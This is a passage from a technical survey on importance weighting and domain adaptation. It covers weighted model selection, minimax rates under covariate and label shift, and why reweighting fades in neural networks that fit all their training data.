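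The gains were smaller on 14 data sets from brain-computer interfaces, which classify a person's intended movements from electrical signals on the scalp that change between sessions. Reweighting with γ chosen in hindsight beat the unweighted classifier on eight data sets. With γ chosen by weighted cross-validation, it won on five, lost on one and tied on the rest. Weighted cross-validation beat ordinary cross-validation on three data sets and never lost to it. The test sets were small, with 30 to 126 examples each.

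Sugiyama and colleagues point out that an unbiased score can still lead to a bad choice because it has variance. Each held-out loss is multiplied by w, so the variance grows with the weights, just as it does in training. Softer training weights don't help, because the score is unbiased only if it uses the full weights. In the two-value example, suppose we compare the constants 0.2 and 0.8, whose target risks differ by 0.36, on 50 held-out examples. The weighted source score estimates this difference with a standard error of about 0.63, so the worse constant gets the better score about 28% of the time. With 50 labelled target examples, the standard error would be about 0.35, and the worse constant would get the better score about 15% of the time.

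Kouw and Loog (2016), in *On Regularization Parameter Estimation under Covariate Shift*, found that weighted validation can also favour the wrong setting fairly consistently. They chose the regularisation strength of a linear classifier from 100 source examples. When each class had four times as much variance in the target as in the source, the best strength averaged 296, but unweighted validation chose 4 on average and validation with the true weights chose 77. All four methods of estimating weights did worse than the true weights, with averages between −14 and 64. The true weights have an infinite second moment here, by the earlier result for Gaussians, so a typical sample contains too few of the outlying inputs that matter in the target.

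Several methods reduce the variance of the score. One is a correction by Kouw, Krijthe and Loog that subtracts a multiple of w−1. *Towards Accurate Model Selection in Deep Unsupervised Domain Adaptation* (2026) uses the same kind of correction for neural networks and keeps the score unbiased.

### Averaging over exponents

Choosing one exponent wastes information if several perform about equally well. In August 2026, Zhang and colleagues proposed averaging models fitted with different exponents. Their method is for linear regression under covariate shift and uses labelled source examples and unlabelled target inputs.

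They begin with a single fixed exponent γ and known weights. Let h be the vector of input features and θ(γ) the coefficients that the fit approaches with unlimited data. They show that √m times the estimation error approaches a normal distribution with covariance

Σ(γ)⁻¹ [Σ_b(γ) + Σ_ε(γ)] Σ(γ)⁻¹

Here Σ(γ) is the source average of w^γ h hᵀ. Σ_ε(γ) is the noise variance times the source average of w^(2γ) h hᵀ, and Σ_b(γ) is that same average with the linear model's squared misfit as an extra factor inside the average. Raising γ generally increases the variance through the factor w^(2γ), while θ(γ) reaches the target's best coefficients at γ = 1. In the two-value example, the only feature is a constant, and Σ_b produces the small misfit term. A γ of about 0.65 gives an excess risk of 0.20, the same as α = 2/3.

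The method fits a model for each exponent on a grid from 0 to 1, then averages the coefficients with nonnegative weights that add up to 1. It chooses these averaging weights to minimise

(average squared difference from the fully weighted model's predictions on target inputs) + φ × (noise variance) × (overlap)

The fully weighted model stands in for the unknown truth because it has little bias. But it is noisy. Models with larger exponents share more of its noise, so they look better than they are. The overlap term, a trace like the one in Shimodaira's criterion, corrects for this. A multiplier of φ = 2 makes the criterion approximately unbiased. If one averages only the unweighted and fully weighted fits in the two-value example, φ = 2 gives the same answer as Shimodaira's criterion.

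Zhang and colleagues prove two main results about the averaging weights, one of which covers misspecified linear models. In that case, the excess target error divided by that of the best possible average approaches 1 as the samples grow, provided the importance weights are bounded and accurately estimated. The guarantee is fairly weak because the excess error includes the misfit that no linear model can avoid. Full weighting also approaches this minimum error under the same conditions, so it satisfies the same guarantee, and the theorem is no reason to prefer averaging in large samples.

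If the model is well-specified, the unweighted fit has the lowest error of all the averages at every sample size. They prove that in this case the averaging weights concentrate on exponents near 0, provided φ grows with the sample size and some further conditions hold. A fixed φ isn't enough. When Y is only noise in the two-value example, φ = 2 puts all the weight on the unweighted fit in about 68% of data sets, however large they are. With φ = log m, the share rises from about 84% at 50 examples to 95% at 1,600. At 50 examples, this stronger penalty lowers the average excess risk from 0.14 to 0.11 if Y is only noise, but raises it from 0.29 to 0.32 if Y depends on X and weighting is needed.

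In simulations with six inputs and a misspecified model, the version with φ = log n, where n is the smaller of the two sample sizes, stayed competitive at all noise levels. The unweighted fit did well with few examples and a lot of noise, and stronger weighting did better as the noise fell. In a separate simulation with a well-specified model, the average weight on the unweighted fit moved toward 1 as the source grew from 25 to 1,600 examples, but more slowly when the shift was larger.

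They also predicted birth weights from US birth records, with 2016 as the source and 2024 as the target. Each of the 1,000 repetitions used 1,000 unlabelled target records and another 1,000 labelled ones for testing. The table shows how much each method's squared error exceeded that of the best method in the same repetition, averaged over all repetitions, in hundredths of a squared kilogram.

| Method | 50 source examples | 100 | 150 | 200 |
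| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Averaging, φ = log n | 1.031 | 0.217 | 0.077 | 0.051 |
| Averaging, φ = 2 | 1.067 | 0.237 | 0.082 | 0.053 |
| Weighted cross-validation | 1.100 | 0.234 | 0.105 | 0.070 |
| No weighting | 1.117 | 0.261 | 0.113 | 0.088 |
| Shimodaira's criterion | 1.271 | 0.277 | 0.120 | 0.072 |
| Full weighting | 1.423 | 0.349 | 0.183 | 0.099 |

Averaging with φ = log n was best at every sample size, and full weighting was worst. Shimodaira's criterion did worse than no weighting until there were 200 examples, which again suggests that choosing a single value from a small sample can add more error than it removes. The differences are small in absolute terms. At 200 examples, averaging beat no weighting by 0.00037 squared kilograms, which is the squared error of a prediction that is off by 19 grams. The ranking comes from only one real data set, so it is hard to say how general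 it is.

### Which rule needs which data

| Rule | Labels needed | Other requirements | Where it applies |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Minimising the bound | Source and target | Unlabelled inputs, a complexity constant and an assumption about λ | Classification |
| Validation on target labels | Source and target, with some target labels held out | None | Any loss and any kind of shift |
| Shimodaira's criterion | Source | Importance weights | Models with a smooth likelihood, under covariate shift |
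| Weighted cross-validation | Source | Importance weights | Any loss, under covariate or label shift |
| Averaging over exponents | Source | Importance weights and unlabelled target inputs | Linear regression under covariate shift |

The three rules that use only source labels can't detect posterior drift. Suppose the target labels in the two-value example are −X plus noise, so the best constant for the target is −0.8. The source labels and unlabelled target inputs are unchanged, so these rules still select α near 2/3 on average. The resulting constant of about 0.6 is further from −0.8 than the unweighted 0.2, and its excess risk is about 0.96 higher, ignoring sampling noise. Fifty labelled target examples would be enough to estimate that difference with a standard error of about 0.23, so even a small labelled sample is useful for checking the chosen weight, as Chen and Feng do in their selection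 method.

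## How much can source data help, and is reweighting the best way to use them?

A rule for choosing α finds the best setting of one training method, but doesn't show whether a different method could get much more out of the same data. Statisticians study that question with minimax rates, which are defined for a class of problems, such as all pairs of source and target that satisfy covariate shift with weights below 10. A method's worst-case error is its highest expected excess target risk on any problem in the class, and the minimax risk is the lowest worst-case error that any method can achieve. The minimax rate is how fast the minimax risk falls as the samples grow. For estimating an average from n measurements with bounded variance, the rate for squared error is 1/n, so halving the worst-case error takes about twice as much data, even with the best method.

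Proving that a rate is the best possible requires a method that achieves it and an argument that no method does better. The argument usually relies on two problems whose data look nearly the same but whose best predictions differ, so no method can do well on both. Rates leave out constants, so two methods with the same rate can still perform quite differently on a real dataset.

### Covariate shift

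Suppose a model predicts the average of a measurement separately for each of ten age groups, and the noise variance within each group is 1. Of 1,000 source patients, 10 are in the oldest group and 110 are in each of the others. The ten groups are equally common in the target population. The variance of a group's estimated average is 1 divided by its number of source patients, so the mean excess squared error on the target is 0.1 × 1/10 + 0.9 × 1/110, or about 0.018. With 1,000 target patients, it would be 0.010. The source data are therefore only as useful as about 550 target examples. Importance weights can't recover any of this loss, because everyone in an age group has the same weight, which leaves the group's average unchanged.

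This model is well-specified because it can represent any ten averages. Ge and colleagues proved that unweighted maximum likelihood is minimax optimal up to a constant factor for well-specified parametric models.

Kernel ridge regression is a less obvious case because it shares information between similar inputs, so weights do change the fit. Even so, Ma, Pathak and Wainwright proved in 2023 that the unweighted version reaches the minimax rate if the importance weights are bounded, the model is well-specified and the regularisation strength is suitable. Della Vecchia, De Vito and colleagues (2025) describe this result in *Computational Efficiency under Covariate Shift in Kernel Ridge Regression* and study how to reduce the computation needed for the weighted version. An exact fit takes time proportional to the cube of the number of source examples, which is impractical above about 100,000.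 They show that building the fitted function from a random subset of the source inputs can take much less computation and still give the best known rates.

Ma, Pathak and Wainwright show that training with truncated weights achieves the minimax rate, up to logarithmic factors, when the weights are unbounded but have a finite second moment.

Gogolashvili and colleagues point out that most results of this kind for flexible models assume a well-specified class, in which case weights are expected to be unnecessary. When the class is misspecified, unweighted kernel ridge regression generally converges to the wrong function for the target, whereas using the true weights makes it converge to the best one. They also prove that clipping the weights at a suitable threshold can make this convergence faster than with the true weights.

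### Label shift

Under label shift, the average label at a given input changes with the label frequencies, so an unweighted regression converges to the wrong function even if the model is well-specified. Gogolashvili (2026), in *Importance Weighting Correction of Regularized Least-Squares for Target Shift*, works out how well a weighted one can do when the weights are known and never exceed W. The excess target risk of weighted kernel ridge regression, relative to the best function in the class, is at most of order

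(W/m)^(2r/(2r+b))

where r, between ½ and 1, measures how smooth that best function is, and b, between 0 and 1, measures how rich the class is. A matching lower bound shows that no method based on the m source examples can improve on this order for every problem in the class.

The exponent is the same as with no shift. The shift only replaces m with m/W, so if the largest weight, W, is 10, 10,000 source examples give about the same guarantee as 1,000 target examples. With r = b = ½, the exponent is 2/3, and doubling W raises the bound by about 59%.

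Wrong weights leave a bias that more source data can't remove, as Gogolashvili proves for this method. Estimating the weights can also take a lot of data when the label is continuous. Liu and Guo prove a best possible rate of N^(−ι/(2ι+2)) for the error in the weight function, where N is the number of examples used to estimate it and ι measures how regular the function is. At ι = 1 this is N^(−1/4), so halving the error takes 16 times as much data.

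### When matching the target's inputs increases the error

The results for covariate shift rely on an assumption about labels that unlabelled target data can't confirm. *Impossibility Theorems for Domain Adaptation* (Ben-David, Luu and colleagues, 2010) gives two small examples that show how much the results depend on this assumption.

In both, the source inputs are uniform between 0 and 1, and a classifier must predict 1 below some threshold and 0 above it. Source labels are 1 below 0.7, 0 between 0.7 and 0.9, and 1 above 0.9. The best threshold for the source is 0.7, which misclassifies only the top tenth of the inputs. The target inputs are uniform between 0.9 and 1, so the importance weights are 10 in that range and 0 elsewhere. Reweighting therefore trains only on source examples labelled 1 and moves the threshold to 1.

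| Target labels between 0.9 and 1 | Target error without weights | Target error with full weights |
| --- | --- | --- |
| All 1, as in the source | 100% | 0% |
| All 0 | 0% | 100% |

In the second row, the covariate shift assumption fails because the same inputs have different labels in source and target, which is called posterior drift. The weights are correct for the inputs, but they place all the emphasis on source examples whose labels are wrong for the target. Partial weighting gives little protection. The mixed error is 0.1 + 0.9α for a threshold at 0.7 and 0.2(1−α) for a threshold at 1, so the classifier switches from 0.7 to 1 once α exceeds 1/11, or about 0.09.

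The labelled source data and unlabelled target data would look the same in both cases, and so would the divergence between the source and target inputs. The joint error λ would be 0.2 in the first case and 0.1 in the second, so someone who knew only that λ was small still could not tell which case applied.

Ben-David and colleagues then prove that no algorithm can avoid the problem. Suppose the source inputs in the top tenth fall only on the odd-numbered points of a fine grid, and the target inputs only on the even-numbered points. No input then occurs in both distributions, so covariate shift formally holds whatever labels the target has. Two targets can therefore have opposite labels, as in the earlier case, and for every algorithm there is at least one of the two on which its error is at least 50% with a probability of at least one half.

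A second theorem uses a similar construction for distributions that are close by the HΔH-divergence but have no good joint classifier. Assuming covariate shift therefore can't replace either a small divergence or a small joint error. When both are small, training on the source already works and the assumption adds nothing. These are worst-case results, and stronger assumptions, such as enough overlap between the inputs, can rule out these constructions. But Ben-David and colleagues argue that the difficulty is realistic when the set of possible inputs is much larger than the samples, because the same input then rarely appears in both samples. For example, two hospitals will almost never have identical X-rays.

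### Posterior drift with a shared best classifier

A source example can be worth more than a target example. Cai and Wei consider a source that favours the same label as the target everywhere, with a margin (2P(y = +1 | x) − 1) whose size is at least a constant times the target margin's size raised to a power ζ. If ζ is below 1, the source labels are much more one-sided than the target labels close to the class boundary. At ζ = ½, for example, a target margin of 0.01 goes with a source margin of about 0.1. In the minimax rate, m source examples count as

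m^((2ν+p)/(2ζν+p))

target examples, where p is the number of input variables and ν measures how smooth the target's label probabilities are. With ν = 1 and p = 2, a thousand source examples count as about 10,000 target examples if ζ = ½, 1,000 if ζ = 1 and 100 if ζ = 2.

Cai and Wei reach this rate with a weighted nearest-neighbour classifier. Chen and Feng show that a support vector machine trained on the mixed objective also reaches it when ζ is below 1, if ν and ζ are known when tuning it.

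Transfer exponents, which Steve Hanneke and Samory Kpotufe introduced in 2019, are the main alternative way to measure a source's value. A number ρ is a transfer exponent if every classifier in the class satisfies

(excess target risk)^ρ ≤ C × (excess source risk)

for some constant C. With C = 1, a classifier within 0.01 of the best source risk is within 0.01 of the best target risk if ρ = 1, but only within 0.1 if ρ = 2. The exponent belongs to a pair of distributions, as Chen and Feng note, whereas their conversion curve changes with α. A finite exponent also implies that any classifier with the lowest source risk has the lowest target risk. It therefore can't describe a source whose class boundary is slightly wrong for the target.

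### Strength and tilt

Chen and Feng derive a minimax rate for sources of that kind. The inputs are uniform over a ball in both distributions, and each distribution has a flat class boundary through the centre. An arrow at right angles to the boundary shows the direction in which positive labels become more likely. The target's arrow has length 1. The source's arrow has a component of length s along the target's arrow, called the strength, and a component of length τ at right angles to it, called the tilt. (This s is a single number, unlike the local vote s(x).) For a positive s and a tilt of at most τ, the minimax rate for excess target error is

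1 / [n + m s²/(1 + mτ²)]

The second term in the brackets is the number of target examples that the source is worth, up to a constant. It equals s²/(1/m + τ²). The 1/m represents uncertainty about the source, which more source data reduce. The τ² represents uncertainty about how the source relates to the target, which they don't. With unlimited source data, the term stops at s²/τ². Here is its value for s = 1:

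| Tilt τ | Angle between boundaries | m = 100 | m = 1,000 | m = 10,000 | m = 1,000,000 | Limit |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 0° | 100 | 1,000 | 10,000 | 1,000,000 | None |
| 0.01 | 0.6° | 99 | 909 | 5,000 | 9,901 | 10,000 |
| 0.1 | 5.7° | 50 | 91 | 99 | 100 | 100 |
| 0.5 | 27° | 3.8 | 4.0 | 4.0 | 4.0 | 4 |

At τ = 0.1, going from 1,000 source examples to an unlimited number helps only as much as adding about nine target labels. The limit on how much source data can help depends only on the angle between the boundaries, since s/τ is one over the tangent of that angle. At 45 degrees, unlimited source data helps about as much as one target example.

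The limit exists because the same source data can be consistent with different targets. Suppose we know the source's boundary exactly and know that the target's boundary is 5.7 degrees away, but don't know in which direction. The source data would be identical either way, so we could only find the direction from target labels. If we already knew it, we could rotate the source's boundary to match the target's and avoid the limit.

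In this class, reweighting is as good as any other method up to a constant factor, provided that one knows s and τ. Without constants, Chen and Feng's bound for a support vector machine with target weight α is

[α²/n + (1−α)²/m + (1−α)²τ²] / [α + (1−α)s]²

The first two terms in the numerator are the sampling errors of the two datasets, and the third comes from the tilt. The denominator measures how much of the signal in the target's direction remains in the mixture. The bound is lowest when each source example counts s/(1+mτ²) times as much as a target example, and it then equals the minimax rate. When s = 1, this weight is the same as in the one-parameter model from the discussion of choosing α, with t = τ².

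With n = 50, m = 1,000, s = 1 and τ = 0.1, the best α is about 0.35, which gives a bound of 0.0071. The bound is 0.0100 with pooling and 0.0200 with target data alone. Pooling is therefore better than ignoring this source, but no amount of source data can bring the pooled bound below about 0.01.

### Checking a source-assisted fit against target data

In practice nobody knows s and τ. Chen and Feng propose a selector that doesn't need them:

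1. Split both labelled samples into separate parts.
2. Use one part of each sample to estimate the strength s. If the estimate isn't clearly positive, return a classifier trained on target data alone.
3. Otherwise, train a candidate on other parts of both samples, counting each source example s times as much as a target example.
4. Use another part of the target sample to estimate the target's boundary, and draw a band around it to allow for the error in this estimate.
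5. Accept the candidate if it agrees with the estimated boundary everywhere outside the band. If it doesn't, return the target-only classifier.

The candidate may disagree with the estimated boundary inside the band, because the target data can't determine the labels there and the source data may be able to. These disagreements add little error. The band's width is proportional to √(log(e(n+m))/n), and both the share of inputs inside the band and their margins are proportional to that width, so the possible excess error is proportional to the width squared, or log(e(n+m))/n.

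For any source, however misleading, the selector's excess error is at most a constant times log(e(n+m))/n, compared with 1/n for the best target-only method. With n = 50 target and m = 1,000 source examples, the logarithm is about 8, so the guarantee may be weak at small sample sizes. If the source belongs to the strength-and-tilt class, the selector's error is within the same logarithmic factor of the minimax rate, and the factor disappears when there is no tilt.

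Surprisingly, step 3 can ignore the tilt. When the tilt is large, the candidate may be much worse than one with the ideal weight. But the source is then little more useful than the target sample, so falling back on target data is worse by at most a constant factor.

The selector is mainly a proof of what is possible. Step 5 checks the candidate on a grid with a spacing of (n+m)^(−3). With 1,050 examples and two input variables, that grid would have roughly 10¹⁸ points, and Chen and Feng don't have an efficient version. The guarantee also assumes that the target has a flat boundary through the centre.

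In their simulations, they used a simpler rule. They tried a range of source weights, evaluated each by cross-validation on the target data, and used the source only if this lowered the average held-out hinge loss by more than 0.01. They tested the rule on the spiral class boundary with 50 target examples, over 1,000 repetitions. When source and target were identical, pooling performed almost as well as the best available weight in each repetition. Cross-validation did much better than target-only training but not as well as pooling when the source was large, because it had to determine from 50 examples whether the source could be trusted.

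The rule was more useful with worse sources. It gave the source less weight as the source labels became noisier or the source's spiral rotated away from the target's. With 1,000 source examples and a rotation of 90 degrees, pooling did worse than target-only training and was consistently wrong over large regions. Cross-validation substantially reduced these errors.

At 135 degrees, two fixed weights failed. With α = 0.5, the source and target votes nearly cancelled in many places, and the predicted label there varied from one training sample to the next. With pooling, the source had about 95% of the total weight, so the classifier learned the source's labels and made the same mistakes every time. Cross-validation chose target data alone in all 100 repetitions that Chen and Feng ran to map the predictions at this angle.

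### A source with reversed labels

Discarding a source like that can waste information. Suppose a source has s = −1 and no tilt, so it favours the wrong label everywhere. The bound for the mixed objective is lowest at α = 1, where it equals 1/n and the source adds nothing. But reversing every source label changes s to +1 and the rate to 1/(n+m). With 50 target and 1,000 source examples, this reduces the rate from 0.020 to less than 0.001.

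Giving each example its own weight is more flexible than using a single α, so Chen and Feng ask whether any nonnegative weights could match label reversal. In their problems, one label is more likely everywhere in the target, with an average probability of 75% to 81%, and the other is more likely in the source, with a probability of 95% to 97.5%. The learner knows that the labels are reversed, but not which label is more likely in the target. It can predict the opposite of the source's majority label.

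A support vector machine with a Gaussian kernel can't always do this. If every example in both samples has the label that is less likely under the target distribution, an exact fit predicts that label everywhere, whatever the weights and tuning. This is rare, but much more likely than a wrong majority in a large source sample. If n is at most half of m, the best worst-case error with nonnegative weights is at least 0.8 × (19/16)^(m/2) times the best possible worst-case error, a factor that grows exponentially with m.

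Under the theorem, weights can still help with reversed labels because they may depend on the labels. A learner could work out which label the target favours and give weight only to examples with that label, which fails only if the sample has no such examples. With 5 target and 20 source examples, the theorem's lower bound on the error with weights is about 0.00018, and its upper bound for label reversal is about 0.00000004. The ratio is over 4,500, but both errors are tiny. In practice, the loss from using a single α is probably a bigger concern, because a single α leaves the reversed source unused in every sample.

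Reversing labels, or moving the boundary as Wang and Ning do, also requires knowing how source and target are related. If we don't know whether the source labels are reversed, we have to infer it from target labels. When one label occurs 75% of the time in the target, the majority of five target labels is wrong about 10% of the time, and the majority of 25 about 0.3%.

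## Does reweighting still work in networks that fit all their training data?

Weights usually change a fitted model because the model can't avoid every error, and the weights determine which errors matter most. A large neural network can often fit every training example, which leaves no errors to trade off. If some setting of its parameters brings every training loss to zero, that setting also brings Σ v_i ℓ_i to zero for any positive weights v_i, and any other minimiser of the sum must make every loss zero too. The weighted and unweighted objectives therefore have the same minimisers. The multiplier 1−α+αw is positive at every α below 1, so all these values of α give the same set of solutions.

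Many solutions usually fit all the training data, and they can give very different predictions for new inputs. Training returns one of them, so positive weights can generally matter only by changing the path that training takes. However, a weight of exactly zero removes an example, so the network no longer has to fit it. Positive weights also directly affect the prediction when two examples have identical inputs but different labels, because no network can fit both.

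### Why long training cancels the weights

The simplest case is a linear model with squared error and more parameters than examples. Zhai, Dan and colleagues (2022), in *Understanding Why Generalized Reweighting Does Not Improve Over ERM*, point out that each step of gradient descent changes the parameters by a linear combination of the training inputs. The weights affect how much each input contributes. But if the inputs are linearly independent, only one combination, added to the starting parameters, fits all the labels. For example, suppose the inputs are (1, 0, 1) and (0, 1, 1), their labels are 3 and 0, and the parameters start at zero. Infinitely many parameter vectors fit both examples, but only (2, −1, 1) is a linear combination of the two inputs. With small enough steps, gradient descent converges to that vector whether the first example has a weight of 1 or 100.

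Classification is different because the cross-entropy loss never reaches zero. If the data are separable, meaning that a linear model can classify every training example correctly, scaling up that model's parameters always lowers the loss. The parameters therefore grow without limit, and the predicted labels depend only on their direction. Soudry, Hoffer and colleagues (2017), in *The Implicit Bias of Gradient Descent on Separable Data*, proved that this direction converges to that of the maximum-margin classifier, whose boundary is as far as possible from the nearest training examples.

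To see what happens to the weights, let z_i be the score of example i times its label, +1 or −1. This is the example's margin under the model, which is a different quantity from the margin m(x) of a distribution. For large margins the logistic loss log(1 + e^(−z)) is close to e^(−z), so a weighted example contributes

v_i e^(−z_i) = e^(−(z_i − log v_i))

Weighting an example by v_i therefore has the same effect as subtracting log v_i from its margin. That amount is fixed while the margins keep growing, so it matters less and less.

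Two training points show how slow this is. Put a positive example at x = 1 and a negative one at x = −1, and let the score be ax + b. Use the loss e^(−z), give the positive example a weight of W and start from a = b = 0. In the limit of small steps, the two margins grow as log(2Wt + 1) and log(2t + 1), where t is the number of steps times the learning rate. Without weights the boundary is always at 0. With W = 100 it moves as follows:

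| Training time t | Boundary | Weighted training loss |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | −0.66 | 0.83 |
| 100 | −0.30 | 0.01 |
| 10,000 | −0.19 | 0.0001 |
| 1,000,000 | −0.14 | 0.000001 |

The distance from 0 shrinks roughly like 1/log t, the rate that Soudry and colleagues prove for almost all separable datasets. The weight still has a visible effect long after the model has fitted both points.

Xu, Ye and Ruan (2021), in *Understanding the role of importance weighting for deep learning*, extend the theory to weighted training. For a linear model on m separable examples, with weights between 1/M and M, they bound the distance from the maximum-margin direction after t steps by a constant times

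[log m + KL(p* ‖ v) + M] / (g log t)

Here g is the largest achievable margin, v contains the weights rescaled to add up to 1, and p* contains each example's share in determining the maximum-margin boundary. The weights appear only in the numerator, so they can change how fast training converges but not which boundary it converges to. The bound is lowest when the heavily weighted examples are those closest to the boundary, a condition that doesn't depend on the target distribution.

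Xu and colleagues study nonlinear networks that separate the training data and whose outputs scale with their parameters. They prove that as the regularisation penalty shrinks towards zero, the smallest margin, measured after rescaling the parameters to length 1, approaches its largest possible value however the training examples are weighted. This result is weaker than the one for linear models, because two networks can have the same smallest margin and still disagree about new inputs.

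The shift itself still hurts target performance. Even for a network that fits all its training data, their bound on target error contains a term proportional to √(E_S[w²]/m) divided by the margin. So although reweighting has stopped working, the source sample is no more informative about the target than before.

### How the effect fades in practice

The maximum-margin boundary depends only on where the training points are, so copying a point or giving it a larger weight doesn't move the boundary. Byrd and Lipton (2019), in *What is the Effect of Importance Weighting in Deep Learning?*, asked whether the same is true of realistic networks. They trained a convolutional network to tell cats from dogs in CIFAR-10, with 5,000 training images of each, and gave either class up to 256 times the weight of the other. Early in training, the weights strongly affected the share of test images that the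 network labelled as dogs. After 1,000 epochs (passes over the data), this share had no clear relation to the weights. All the unregularised networks reached between 80% and 85% test accuracy.

The networks also labeled individual images similarly. On average, 82% of 17 differently weighted models gave a test image the same label, compared with 78% of networks that differed only in their random initialization. The 82% figure uses majority votes over nine initializations, which removes some randomness, so the two figures aren't strictly comparable.

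Byrd and Lipton also flipped the labels of 5% of the training images in each class, because cats and dogs may be so distinct that the same classifier is best for any class frequencies. If a model can't tell which of the labels are wrong, any weight ratio above 19 makes it best to predict the favoured label for every image. But their network could fit the noisy training set, and the weights still had little effect.

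The effect of the weights can take a long time to fade. Byrd and Lipton also trained BERT, a language model from 2018, to recognise whether two sentences mean the same thing. With the more extreme weights, the share of positive predictions took over 100 epochs to settle, whereas people typically train BERT on such tasks for three or four. In a test with all ten CIFAR-10 classes, weighting helped correct for label shift early in training, but the benefit later disappeared. Lipton and colleagues had trained their label-shift networks for only 10 epochs, which may be why their weights were useful.

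Some kinds of regularisation preserve part of the effect of reweighting. An L2 penalty, which adds a multiple of the squared parameters to the loss, stops the parameters from growing without limit, so log v_i stays large enough to matter. Byrd and Lipton found that the weights kept some influence with this penalty. Dropout, which switches off random units during training, doesn't limit the parameters and didn't help. Batch normalisation, which rescales the values passed between layers, preserved some of the effect in a residual network, and removing it made the effect vanish. Byrd and Lipton couldn't explain the batch normalisation result, since the final layer's parameters still grew large.

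With a penalty, however, the size of the correction depends on the penalty as well as the weight. In the two-point example, if regularisation fixes the slope a and leaves b free, the best boundary is at −(log W)/(2a). A weight of 100 moves it to −0.46 if a = 5, but only to −0.23 if a = 10. The density ratio alone therefore does not determine the correction, and one has to tune the penalty on data that represent the target.

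Zhai and colleagues' theory covers any method that repeatedly weights the training examples, including distributionally robust optimisation, which raises the weight of the examples the model currently gets most wrong. For extremely wide networks trained with squared error, if the weights settle at positive values, the final predictions approach those of unweighted training as the width grows. With an L2 penalty, if the training loss still falls below ε, the predictions differ from those of unpenalised, unweighted training by at most the order of √ε. The penalty can therefore make a large difference only if it noticeably worsens the fit to the training data.

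A linear model trained on six images of handwritten digits reached the same parameters whether the examples were unweighted, had fixed weights or had weights that changed during training. This held both without a penalty and with a penalty of 0.1. At a penalty of 10, the training loss stayed above zero and the three solutions differed.

Zhai and colleagues acknowledge two main limitations of the theory. It requires networks so wide that they behave almost like linear models in their parameters, and long training without early stopping. They note that weighted methods can beat unweighted training on some easy tasks if training stops early, but they also cite comparisons on real datasets where early stopping brought no significant improvement.

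### Changing the tail of the loss

Wang, Chatterji and colleagues (2022), in *Is Importance Weighting Incompatible with Interpolating Classifiers?*, argue that the loss causes the failure, and that a model can fit all its data and still respond to weights. Weights cancel because e^(−z) falls so fast with the margin z that a small increase in the margin offsets any weight. Their alternative loss behaves like 1/z^q for large margins, where q is the exponent the paper calls α, renamed here to avoid confusion with the target weight.

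If a loss falls like 1/z^q, offsetting a weight requires the margin to grow by a constant factor, not a constant amount. In the two-point example, let u be the margin of the positive example and v that of the negative one. Gradient descent then tends to the direction that minimises

W/u^q + 1/v^q

for parameters of a fixed length. The solution has u/v = W^(1/(q+2)). With q = 1 and W = 100, the ratio of margins is about 4.6 and the boundary tends to −0.65. Longer training no longer returns it to 0.

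Because of the exponent, the usual weights may also be too small. Wang and colleagues study two clusters of inputs in a space with many more dimensions than there are examples. The source has K examples of the common class for each example of the rare one, and the target is balanced, so importance weighting would ordinarily give the rare class K times the weight of the common one. They prove that with q = 1 and a relative weight of about K³, the target error goes to zero as the problem grows, provided the clusters are far enough apart. The maximum-margin classifier has an error of at least 1/8 if the imbalance is severe enough.

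The cube arises because examples in so many dimensions are nearly at right angles, like the two points above once b counts as a parameter. A weight of W then multiplies an example's contribution to the classifier by only W^(1/3), so making one rare example count as much as K common ones requires W = K³. The usual argument for a weight of K is that it makes the weighted loss an unbiased estimate of target risk, but this is of little use for a model that has already brought the loss close to zero.

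They also tested the loss on cats and dogs, using Byrd and Lipton's architecture. The training set had ten times as many cats as dogs, and the test set had equal numbers of each. The table gives average test accuracy over ten runs with q = 1.

| Loss and stopping rule | No weights | Ordinary weights | Weights to the power 3/2 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Cross-entropy, all training data fitted | 60.5% | 57.8% | 57.4% |
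| Polynomial tail, all training data fitted | 56.4% | 60.4% | 63.0% |
| Cross-entropy, stopped early | – | 62.5% | 61.2% |
| Polynomial tail, stopped early | – | 63.4% | 63.5% |

Weighting clearly improves accuracy with the polynomial loss but not with cross-entropy, as the theory predicts. With ordinary weights, however, the polynomial loss only matches unweighted cross-entropy. Even with the larger weights, it does about as well as weighted cross-entropy with early stopping, which is much simpler. All these accuracies are far below the 80% to 85% that Byrd and Lipton got with 5,000 images of each class, and no choice of loss or weights makes up for having only about 400 dog images to train on.

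### Larger models can make reweighting worse

Sagawa, Raghunathan and colleagues (2020), in *An investigation of why overparameterization exacerbates spurious correlations*, studied how model size affects reweighted training. In one task, networks classified whether a celebrity in a photo had blond hair. Hair colour was correlated with gender in the training data, and blond men were the smallest of the four groups defined by hair colour and gender. Reweighting gave every group the same total weight. The narrowest network had a worst-group error of 25.6%. Wider networks had a lower average error, but once they fitted all the training data, their worst-group error exceeded 60%.

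Sagawa and colleagues suggest that large models tend towards solutions that memorise as few examples as possible. Their main simulation has 3,000 training examples. A spurious feature is almost perfectly reliable for the 90% in the majority groups and misleading for the other 10%, so a model that relies on it has to memorise about 300 examples. The genuine feature works equally well in every group but is noisier. The best prediction from it is wrong about 16% of the time, so a model that relies on it has to memorise about 480 examples. A model that can memorise everything would therefore tend to use the spurious feature. A small model can't memorise the minority examples, and because they have large weights, errors on them add a lot to the training loss, so it has to use the genuine feature.

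Deleting majority examples changes how many examples need memorising, whereas reweighting them doesn't. If the groups are equally large, the spurious feature is wrong for half of the examples and the genuine one is again wrong for about 16%. Sagawa and colleagues found that training on such a balanced subset made larger networks better on the worst group, even though balancing discarded over 95% of the celebrity photos. Byrd and Lipton had also found that removing examples of one class affected their networks' predictions when reweighting that class did not.

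A spurious feature may still be useful on the source. *Spurious Correlations in High Dimensional Regression* (2025) proves that unweighted training faces a trade-off between relying less on such a feature and keeping test loss low on the training distribution. Learning to ignore the feature can therefore raise source risk, as moving α towards the target generally does.

### Adjusting the scores instead of the weights

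Label shift can be corrected by adjusting the network's class scores instead of reweighting the training examples. The network computes a score f_y(x), called a logit, for each class y before converting the scores to probabilities. *Long-Tail Learning via Logit Adjustment* (Menon, Jayasumana and colleagues, 2020) describes two ways to adjust these scores for a balanced target.

The first is to train as usual and then predict the class with the highest value of

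f_y(x) − κ log π_y

where π_y is the class's frequency in the source. With κ = 1 this is the label-shift posterior formula in logarithmic form. For a target that isn't balanced, one would add the logarithm of the class's importance weight instead. Values of κ between 0 and 1 have the same effect on these probabilities as the flattening exponent γ.

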